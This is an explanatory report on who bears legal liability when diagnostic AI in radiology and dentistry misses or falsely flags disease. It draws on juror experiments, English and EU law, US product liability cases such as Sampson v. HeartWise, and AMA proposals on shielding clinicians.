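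Bernstein's team then tested whether the order of reading affects blame, in an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. All 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with stroke symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can worsen a bleed, and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, she read it first without AI and then again with the flag.

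The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had done a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when she had done two. The difference is about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). The lower figure is close to the 56% found in the earlier experiment when no AI was used. An unaided first reading may therefore remove most of the extra blame that follows a correct AI flag, although more than half the participants still thought that the radiologist had failed in her duty after two readings.

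The second radiologist, unlike the first, both looked twice and formed an opinion before seeing the flag. A third version, in which she looked twice but only after seeing the flag, could have shown which difference mattered. The result also doesn't show that the second workflow is safer, because both radiologists missed the same bleed and the patient suffered the same injury. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that nobody has tested whether two readings reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality. Neither experiment included a clinician who treated a false finding.

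Written scenarios are also a poor substitute for a trial. Participants read a short account and answered without seeing the scan, hearing experts or discussing the case. Deliberation could make the effect larger or smaller. If twelve people voted independently at the rates in the second experiment, a majority would side with the patient on about 94% of juries after a single reading and 47% after two readings. Real jurors influence one another and hear the same evidence, so these figures don't predict verdicts, but they show how a moderate difference between individuals could become a large one between juries. However, a good expert witness might persuade jurors that the flag was easy to dismiss, and the difference could disappear.

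### Countries where experts carry more weight

English judges normally decide negligence claims without a jury, and German courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinions are often decisive. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested whether doctors judge one another as lay people do. They asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and her physician had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other careful physicians could have made the same decision.

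When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups rated accepting its advice as more reasonable than rejecting it. The German physicians' average ratings were 6.03 for accepting and 5.31 for rejecting, and the American adults' were 5.45 and 4.74. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting its advice received similar ratings. The American results replicated those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), an earlier experiment with 2,000 adults.

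A physician who rejected standard advice also gave a nonstandard dose, so the lower rating could reflect the dose rather than the disagreement with the AI. Comparing the two physicians who gave a nonstandard dose helps separate these explanations. American adults rated the one who followed the AI about 0.4 points higher than the one who rejected its advice, and German physicians rated that physician about 0.8 points higher. German lay people rated the two almost the same. The AI's support therefore seems to have mattered to the American adults and the German physicians.

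These results suggest that a system led by experts would not necessarily protect clinicians from blame for overruling AI. But the experiment concerned a drug dose, and a radiologist who rejects a box that AI has drawn on an image is making a different kind of decision. The physicians also worked at four university hospitals and, unlike a court-appointed expert, had no other expert evidence to weigh. All the average ratings were above the midpoint of the scale, so participants generally thought a careful physician could make even the least popular decision.

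### Fear of overruling the software

A patient may sue a radiologist who wrongly rejects an AI flag. If the radiologist instead accepts a false flag, the patient has another scan or a biopsy, and the radiologist seldom hears about it again. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both juror experiments, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this difference discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI. Patients then go through the anxiety and discomfort of needless tests, which everyone helps pay for.

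A simple model shows how the pressure could work. Let p be the chance that the flagged finding is real, L the expected cost to the radiologist of dismissing a real finding, and c the cost to her of ordering an unnecessary test. If she considers only her own interests, she orders the test when:

p × L > c, or p > c ÷ L

Suppose she normally orders a test when the chance of disease is above 2%. In the brain-bleed experiment, a correct flag raised the share of participants siding with the patient from about 56% to 73%, a relative increase of roughly 30%. If L rose by the same proportion, her threshold would fall to about 1.5%. She would then also test patients with a chance of disease between 1.5% and 2%, and more than 98 in 100 of them would not have the disease. The model leaves out her concern for the patient, which might make her more or less likely to test.

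In the same experiment, participants blamed the radiologist slightly less when the AI had also missed the bleed, so she has less reason to worry about a scan the AI didn't flag. Legal pressure may therefore reinforce automation bias by making radiologists more reluctant to reject flags without encouraging them to search unflagged scans for longer.

None of these experiments measured whether radiologists order more tests for this reason, but indirect evidence shows that lawsuits worry them. *Radiologist burnout* reports that in a survey of the Society of Breast Imaging, more than 52% of respondents named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It also notes that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings on the images, including false positives, so a lawyer could later find every flag the radiologist rejected.

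Results from screening are mixed. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists raised almost the same number of false alarms with AI as without it. But Sweden compensates injured patients largely through no-fault insurance, so its radiologists have less reason to fear a lawsuit. In the large American study from DeepHealth, general radiologists recalled more women with AI, but a larger share of the women they recalled had cancer, so better detection could explain the increase.

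Researchers could test the effect by telling half of a group of radiologists that the hospital will keep the software's flags and telling the other half that it will delete them. If the first half recalled more healthy women from the same set of mammograms, fear of the record would be a likely cause.

### The hospital's liability for its staff and its software

NHS Resolution thinks negligence claims are far more likely to target the NHS organisation that treated the patient than the AI developer. Its indemnity schemes cover these claims, including those that involve AI. Clinicians in private practice depend on their own insurance or indemnity. Medical Protection, which provides such indemnity to doctors and dentists, warns in a paper quoted by Phillips that clinicians could become a "liability sink" for systems they have little control over. Medical Protection has a financial interest in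 shifting liability to others, but its worry is reasonable where a clinician neither chose the software nor set its threshold.

A hospital can be liable for an employee's negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong. This vicarious liability requires a person to have been negligent. Software is not a legal person, so a hospital cannot be vicariously liable for the software's own mistake, as the barrister Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI*.

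English hospitals also owe patients a non-delegable duty of care, a point the taskforce added in its final statement. Under this duty, they remain responsible for the care they have undertaken to provide even if someone else carries it out. An NHS trust that uses a developer's diagnostic tool cannot escape liability by blaming a defect in the tool, because diagnosis is part of the care it undertook to provide. According to A&O Shearman, the trust could be liable even if it took every reasonable step to keep patients safe. It could then seek a contribution from the developer.

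The non-delegable duty matters most for scans that no clinician reads. If software clears a chest X-ray and misses a tumour, there may be no negligent radiologist for whom the hospital is vicariously liable. The patient would have to rely on the non-delegable duty, or show that managers were careless in choosing, testing or monitoring the system.

It is less clear what counts as a defect. Software with a sensitivity of 90% will miss 10% of cancers even when it works as the developer described. No ruling settles how courts should treat such a miss. A court could decide that it is an accepted limit of a careful screening programme, just as a competent radiologist can overlook a cancer without negligence, or that the hospital took on the risk when it stopped having people read the scans.

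### Choosing, testing and monitoring the system

A hospital can also be negligent in its own decisions. The taskforce considers that failing to carry out due diligence on an AI system is likely to be a breach, especially if the system is new or comes from an untested provider. This should include testing the software on the hospital's own patients and machines. The program for periapical lesions, for example, missed more of them on routine scans than in its original evaluation. A practice that bought it based on the original figures and never tested it would find that hard to defend if the higher miss rate harmed a patient.

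Training has to cover each tool's limitations as well as its controls, and NHS Resolution advises organisations to teach staff about these limitations and keep records of the training. It also recommends monitoring for drift, a change in performance over time, with set limits and a procedure for reporting problems and changing thresholds. Staffing matters too, although NHS Resolution's guidance does not discuss it in detail. If a department adds software and then cuts reading time so far that nobody can search the whole image, telling staff to "always check the AI" does little to protect patients.

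The patient still has to prove that the hospital's failure caused her harm, and this may be the hardest part of such a claim. Suppose a hospital turned on prompts without any training, and a radiologist then missed a cancer that the software had not marked. In the eye-tracking study, the median reader missed 29% of these cancers without AI and 61% with it. If those rates applied here, the share of misses due to the software would be:

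(61 − 29) ÷ 61 ≈ 52%

That 52% is just over the 50% the patient needs. But the figures come from ten readers and 14 cancers, so a small change in either rate would put the result below 50%. The hospital could also object to the comparison, because even well-trained radiologists might miss more of these cancers with AI than without it. Training would then have prevented fewer than 52% of the misses.

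English courts sometimes relax the ordinary test when several parties each breached a duty and together caused one injury. A patient may then succeed by showing that one party materially contributed to the injury, even if she cannot prove that she would have avoided it without that party's breach. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce saw no reason in principle, in its final statement, why this approach could not apply to AI. This approach might help a patient if a radiologist searched carelessly, the hospital ignored warnings about a faulty update, and nobody can say which failure was decisive.

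### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will give hospitals more specific duties, but those for medical devices do not yet apply. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports that the date for AI built into regulated products, including medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The rules apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that medical devices remain within the high-risk rules.

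Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it and to disregard or override the output. For diagnostic software, this could mean letting a radiologist hide the prompts until she has finished her own reading, though the article does not prescribe a particular display.

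Article 26 applies to deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use the systems. A hospital must follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system works and report risks and incidents, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The people it assigns to oversight must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Even a trained junior radiologist may lack the authority if her manager penalises her for overruling the software, or the support if she has no time to search unflagged images.

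National law determines whether a patient can claim compensation for a breach of these duties. Berz gives the example of Germany, where a person can recover damages if someone violates a law meant to protect people like her. She would still have to show that the hospital's breach, such as a failure to train its staff, caused her injury.

### Missing records

Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months. That is too short for many missed findings. Interval cancers, for example, can take up to two years to appear. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months would no longer know what the software had shown. The patient may not know that the hospital used AI, so she is unlikely to ask for the logs in time.

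In England, the effect of missing evidence depends largely on whether the defendant should have kept it. Berz describes *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet*, in which an employer had failed to make compulsory noise measurements. The court therefore judged the employee's evidence more favourably and the employer's sceptically. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, by contrast, nobody had a duty to preserve the missing call log, so the court refused to draw the conclusion the claimant wanted. If a hospital deletes the software's output before a claim arises, a court could treat the hospital like either defendant, depending on what its policies and professional guidance required it to keep.

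Experts can sometimes fill the gap by running the software again, which the taskforce suggests as a way of proving causation. In a claim over a missed cancer, they could put the original mammogram through the same version at the same threshold and see whether a prompt appears. They need the unaltered image, the version number and the settings to do this. NHS Resolution advises organisations to record which tools and versions they use, and when. These records may not be enough for a cloud product, because only the developer can run the old version, and it may not have kept a copy.

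## The developer's liability and proposals to shift the burden

A patient may have a claim against the developer even if her clinician and hospital took reasonable care. She can sue in negligence, which requires proof that the developer was careless, or under strict product liability, which does not. For a strict claim, she must show that the software counts as a product, that it was defective, and that the defect injured her even though a clinician reviewed the image.

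### Software as a product

Lawmakers wrote the older product rules for physical goods. In the United States the rules differ between states, and courts are still working out whether they cover software, according to Holland & Knight's *Digital Health Liability Law in Flux* (2026). Some patients have sued under these rules anyway. Crowell & Moring's *Unhappy Consumers Will Drive the Next Wave of AI Lawsuits* describes *Lowe v. Cerner*, a 2020 product liability suit over a hospital's system for entering medical orders.

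In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes manufacturers liable for defective products, subject to some defences, as Quarterly Medical Law Review's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) explains. But the Act's definition of a product covers mainly tangible goods, and Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) concludes that it does not apply to software. Phillips, however, notes that the position is not entirely settled, and that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce would apply the Act to AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge, but generally not to standalone AI.

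This distinction could produce odd results. Suppose one hospital buys an X-ray machine with detection software built in, and another uses the same software as a cloud service. If the software misses a tumour, a patient at the first hospital may have a strict liability claim, while a patient at the second would have to prove negligence.

Parliament gave ministers new powers over product safety in the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, but Medical Protection points out that the Act does not settle who is liable for harm. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing product liability, including how it should apply to AI.

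### Proving a defect and its effect

An error by diagnostic software does not by itself prove that the software is defective. DRI's *Product Liability Defenses* (2019), a guide to state laws, explains that a manufacturer in Alabama must make a product reasonably safe for its intended use but is "not an insurer" against all harm. Software can miss cancers even when it works as described, so the patient has to compare it with something better, such as a safer design or the performance the developer promised.

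A patient suing the developer also has to show that a better version of the software would have helped her. Suppose an update lowers the software's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, and a radiologist then overlooks a cancer that the software did not mark. Among 1,000 women with cancer, the old version would miss 100 and the new version 200. If those 200 include all the cancers the old version would have missed, there is a 50% chance that the old version would have marked this woman's cancer. She has to show a chance of more than 50%, so the statistics alone are not enough, even though the update doubled the miss rate.

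Running the old version on her mammogram could settle the point. If it marks the cancer, she only has to show that her radiologist would probably have acted on the mark. But her claim could depend on whether a court can make the developer hand over that version.

The developer will also argue that the radiologist's careless reading caused the harm. Automation bias weakens this argument for missed findings, because the developer can foresee the mistake if it knows that radiologists overlook more unmarked cancers when they use the software. The argument is stronger for false alarms, because a dentist who drills a flagged tooth has made a separate decision to treat it, usually with time to check first.

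### Warnings to the doctor

Most US states apply the learned-intermediary rule to prescription drugs and many medical devices. Under this rule, the manufacturer can meet its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, who knows the patient and decides what to tell her. If courts extend the rule to diagnostic software, a developer could defend itself by pointing to a warning that the patient never saw. The rule makes little sense for software that clears scans by itself, because no doctor reviews the result.

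Boranian (2022), writing on a blog about drug and device litigation, argues that a patient should lose before trial if she has no evidence that a stronger warning would have changed her doctor's decision to prescribe. This rule would defeat many claims against software developers, because a radiologist would probably have used the product even with a better warning.

A drug case in Alabama offers patients a way around the problem. The label for Lialda, a colitis drug, recommended kidney tests before treatment and "periodically" during it, according to FindLaw. Mark Blackburn claimed that this instruction was inadequate. The Alabama Supreme Court held in 2022 that the learned-intermediary rule did not bar such a claim, according to HarrisMartin's *Drug Makers Must Instruct Doctors on How to Mitigate Risks*. It also accepted that he could prove causation by showing that his doctor would have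 prescribed the same drug but monitored him differently. By the same reasoning, a patient could argue that her radiologist would still have used the software but would have searched near the chest wall if the label had identified that area as a weak spot.

The California Supreme Court gave patients another option in *Himes v. Somatics* (2024). It held that a patient can rely on her own likely decision if her doctor would have told her about the stronger warning and a prudent patient would then have refused treatment. A patient with an unnecessary filling might use this argument if her dentist never told her that such AI flags were often wrong.

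### A disclosed error rate as a defence

A dentist who knows an AI tool's false-alarm rate can act on it by checking each flagged tooth before drilling. A developer who gave her an accurate rate and told her to confirm every flag would have a fairly strong defence if she drilled a healthy premolar without checking it.

The figure has to apply to the dentist's own patients, though. In the Cyprus study, 65% of the software's flags were right, but only 28% would be right in a practice where 3% of surfaces have decay. A developer who advertised the 65% figure to that practice without explaining the difference would mislead the dentist, even though the figure was accurate.

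Disclosure is a weaker defence for misses. A radiologist cannot learn from a sensitivity figure which women have cancers the software missed, so she can respond only by searching every mammogram in full. The developer may reply that the instructions already required this. But if it knew that radiologists tend to overlook cancers the software has not marked, a court could ask why it did not also change the design, for example by hiding the prompts until the radiologist had recorded her own findings. The developer could answer that experiments with this design have had mixed results.

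Neither defence is usually necessary for overdiagnosis. The software correctly identified disease, so the patient would struggle to show a defect.

### What developers must disclose

The US rule on image-marking software requires developers to explain where their software may fail and to summarise their performance tests, with separate results for factors such as lesion characteristics and imaging equipment. This should help clinicians see where the software performs poorly, but it does not give them its error rate among their own patients.

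The American Medical Association (AMA) describes a federal rule requiring developers of electronic health records to give users information about the AI in those records. The rule would not normally cover software that a hospital buys separately to read mammograms. Since June 2025, UK rules have required manufacturers to monitor devices in use, investigate serious problems and tell customers about corrective action, according to Quarterly Medical Law Review, though a steady rate of ordinary misses might never count as a serious problem under these rules. From August 2028, the EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk medical software to state its accuracy in the instructions.

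### The Alabama heart-screening case

In May 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court ruled in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.* (Justia) on a claim against a company whose screening software had reported a man's heart measurements as normal.

In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic owned by Isaac Health, which licensed a screening program from HeartWise. His father had died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. Clinic staff ran all of the program's tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise's office in Texas, where employees entered them into software. The software compared each measurement with fixed protocols and reported it as normal or abnormal.

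The report listed Sampson's heart ultrasound measurements as normal. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the actual ultrasound images before Sampson died, and that he did not believe the clinic had sent them to HeartWise. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He collapsed and died less than three weeks later. A private autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition.

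His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors for negligence, and accused HeartWise and the clinic of fraud. She did not bring a product liability claim, so the court never decided whether the software was a product or had a defect.

HeartWise relied on its licence. Clause 2.4 stated that the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", and clause 7.6 left it free to practise medicine as before. These terms were only part of the reason HeartWise succeeded, though Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, attributes its success to them.

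The court accepted that a serious mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient. It held that HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and using accurate protocols. The widow had not alleged a failure in either and had no evidence of one. Her complaint concerned interpretation, diagnosis and referral, which were the doctors' work. She argued on appeal that HeartWise had designed the program badly, but her complaint had not alleged this and her experts did not support it. Her own cardiologist said the program was meant for people in their fifties and blamed the clinic for using it on a 29-year-old.

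The court also reasoned that the alleged errors were failures of medical care. A state malpractice law governs such failures, and both sides agreed that it did not apply to HeartWise, so the negligence claim against the company failed.

The fraud claim against HeartWise survived. The company's website had promoted the program, and the court found enough evidence that the website had helped persuade Sampson to go. It did not decide whether the advertising was false or had caused his death. The negligence claim against the clinic and its doctors also survived, because they had never asked the lower court to dismiss it.

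The ruling gives developers of image-reading software only limited protection. HeartWise processed measurements that clinic staff had taken, whereas software that marks a mammogram analyses the image itself. A patient who alleged, with an expert's support, that a poorly chosen threshold had caused a miss would be making the kind of claim that this case lacked. A licence that leaves decisions to doctors also may not protect a developer from a fraud claim over promises it advertised to patients.

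### The new EU rules

Directive 2024/2853 will make claims against developers easier in the European Union. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Software will count as a product, whether standalone or part of a device. Medical Protection adds that developers may be liable for unsafe updates and for later changes in systems that continue to learn.

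A patient will still have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but she will have more help. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. In the example of the faulty update, she could ask for the test results of both versions. If the developer does not comply with the order, the court must presume a defect unless the developer proves otherwise.

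A court can also presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that her account is likely. This lower requirement could help a patient considerably in Germany, where judges normally have to be fully convinced of a fact. It would help less in countries where she already needs to show only a probability above 50%.

The directive may help patients more with missed findings than with false ones. When a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, a court must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. A patient could argue that cancer-detection software is similar. The developer would reply that the software's purpose is to assist a radiologist, who must also search the image.

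A liable developer owes the patient full compensation even if a radiologist was also careless, but it can then seek a contribution from the hospital if national law allows. The developer cannot use a contract to avoid liability to the patient, though it may still be able to use one to make the hospital reimburse it.

Patients normally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until their country has passed a law to implement it, so patients in a country that misses the deadline could be left without these rights. Medical Protection expects the directive to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December even without new legislation from Westminster. If it is right, a patient in Belfast could have a strict liability claim over standalone software that a patient in Liverpool would not have. The UK government has not indicated that it plans similar legislation.

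### Proposals from doctors, hospitals and manufacturers

Medical Protection wants the UK to follow the EU and make developers strictly liable for defective AI. It argues, under the term "liability sink", that a clinician can face a claim whether she rejects the AI's correct advice or follows its wrong advice.

Medical Protection describes a hypothetical case in which a 64-year-old man with a cough has a chest X-ray. Software highlights nothing, and a radiologist, reassured, explains away a prominent area near the centre of the right lung. Six months later, doctors find incurable lung cancer. Medical Protection argues that both the radiologist and the developer should be liable. But the only evidence against the software is that it was wrong, which does not prove a defect. The X-ray showed an abnormality that should have prompted further tests, so the radiologist may have been negligent under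 existing law.

Dental Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) gives an example of a false alarm. A man has a sensitive tooth, and software marks decay between two premolars. The dentist drills and finds none. The drilled tooth later fractures, and another dentist traces the pain to a failing filling in a nearby molar. The false flag contributed to both the needless drilling and the missed filling problem, but the first dentist could have tested the neighbouring teeth before drilling.

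In October 2026, the AMA published an issue brief on liability in the United States. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the AMA wants physicians, developers and healthcare organisations to have distinct responsibilities, because physicians do not control much of how AI is built and used. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA also objects to vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses can make a buyer cover the vendor's losses.

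On 9 November, the AMA adopted a policy that goes further. It will seek laws to protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its advice, and to make vendors, manufacturers or distributors liable for defective products, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants to protect physicians who use AI as intended, and to require developers to carry insurance and disclose performance data. The AMA would hold hospitals and insurers responsible for harmful errors by products they require doctors to use.

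Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, because hospitals find it hard to identify flaws in opaque systems. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. It also wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. The FDA is considering a new framework for AI devices, but much of the AI used in healthcare falls outside its authority.

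### Should responsibility follow control and knowledge?

The AMA mainly argues that the party best able to understand and prevent a risk should be liable for it. According to Kallur, its October framework for AI that performs clinical tasks bases accountability on authority, control, knowledge of the risk and ability to prevent harm.

This principle works well when one party clearly had control and knowledge. A developer who hides a known weakness should answer for the resulting misses. In the Alabama case, the clinic chose to use a program for people in their fifties on a 29-year-old, while HeartWise controlled its own advertising. The AMA's earlier policy, quoted in Nashville Medical News' *AMA Advances New Principles to Put AI into Practice*, already held that developers must accept liability for system failure or misdiagnosis on scans that no clinician reads. But the hospital also has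 some control over those scans if it sets the threshold.

Control and knowledge often belong to different parties. The developer knows the average error rate, the hospital knows its patients and machines, and only the radiologist knows how carefully she searched a particular mammogram. Basing liability only on what each party knew would reward a developer for not looking for errors, so courts would also have to ask what each party should have known.

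The principle does not justify complete protection from liability for clinicians either, because they control their own reading. The effect of protecting clinicians who use AI "as intended" depends largely on how that phrase is defined. If it includes the full review that the instructions require, a radiologist who searched only the marked areas would lose her protection, and the law would change little. If it means only that she used the software on a suitable patient, she could skip the full review and still be protected. Combined with protection for rejecting AI advice, this broader definition would leave very few AI-related decisions for which she could be liable.

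### Would protected clinicians check less?

The obvious objection to a shield is that it gives clinicians and hospitals less reason to check. Suppose a full search of unflagged mammograms raises the share of cancers found from 39% to 71%, the two medians in the study by Taib and colleagues. If 1 unflagged mammogram in 2,200 shows cancer, the search finds one more cancer in about 7,000 mammograms. If overlooked cancers cost the hospital an average of £70,000 each, including those that never lead to a claim, the search saves the hospital £10 per mammogram.

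If the search costs £4 in radiologist time and saves the hospital £10 in claims, it is worth doing on financial grounds alone. If the developer pays half of the claims, the hospital saves £5, which still covers the search. If the developer pays three-quarters, the hospital saves only £2.50 and loses money by searching. The costs are invented, but they illustrate that a hospital can still have a financial reason to check when it shares liability with the developer, and may not when the developer bears most of it.

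Radiologists have reasons besides money to check the AI's output, since they care about their patients and can lose their licences. An employed radiologist seldom pays a claim herself, and the hospital's share of the liability may matter more than hers because the hospital decides how much time she has. A new California law takes a more direct approach by requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when using AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026).

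The juror experiments suggest that radiologists have reason to fear blame for rejecting a flag, so protecting them from liability when they do so might reduce unnecessary tests. But protecting them when they rely on a clean result could increase misses. None of these proposals includes an experiment that measures either effect.

Liability would influence developers too. If developers paid for every miss while clinicians remained responsible for acting on false flags, developers would have a reason to lower the threshold at which their systems flag a finding. They would then have fewer claims to pay, and clinicians would have to reject the extra false flags.

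### Shared liability, strict liability, insurance and funds

The main alternatives differ in what they require of the patient and which problems they leave unsolved.

| Arrangement | What the patient must prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared liability in negligence | Each defendant's carelessness and its effect | Slow and unpredictable when several parties contributed |
| Strict liability for developers | A defect and its effect | No payment for an ordinary miss by software that works as described |
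| Compulsory insurance | The same as without insurance | Makes payment more certain but does not decide who is liable |
| Compensation fund | An injury that meets the fund's rules | Little reason to prevent errors if every contributor pays the same |

Phillips favours the flexibility of negligence, because a court can examine everyone's conduct and hold responsible both a careless hospital and a developer that exaggerated its product's accuracy. She accepts that the lack of decided cases makes the outcome hard to predict, and that a developer may be abroad or insolvent. Compulsory insurance would address insolvency. It might also encourage safer software if insurers charged more for products with poor records, but that would require reliable data on misses.

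A compensation fund could help a woman whose cancer the software and a careful radiologist both missed. She probably has no claim in negligence, and strict liability does not help her if the software worked as described. If the software finds 90% of cancers and radiologists overlook 61% of the rest, both would miss about 0.24 cancers per 1,000 mammograms. Paying £100,000 for each missed cancer would cost about £24 per mammogram.

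At the rates in the same study, radiologists reading without AI would have missed nearly half of those cancers. A fund limited to AI would therefore pay some women for misses the software did not cause, and pay nothing to women with the same injury whose radiologists worked alone. Sweden's largely no-fault system avoids this unfairness because it covers patients whether or not their doctors used AI.
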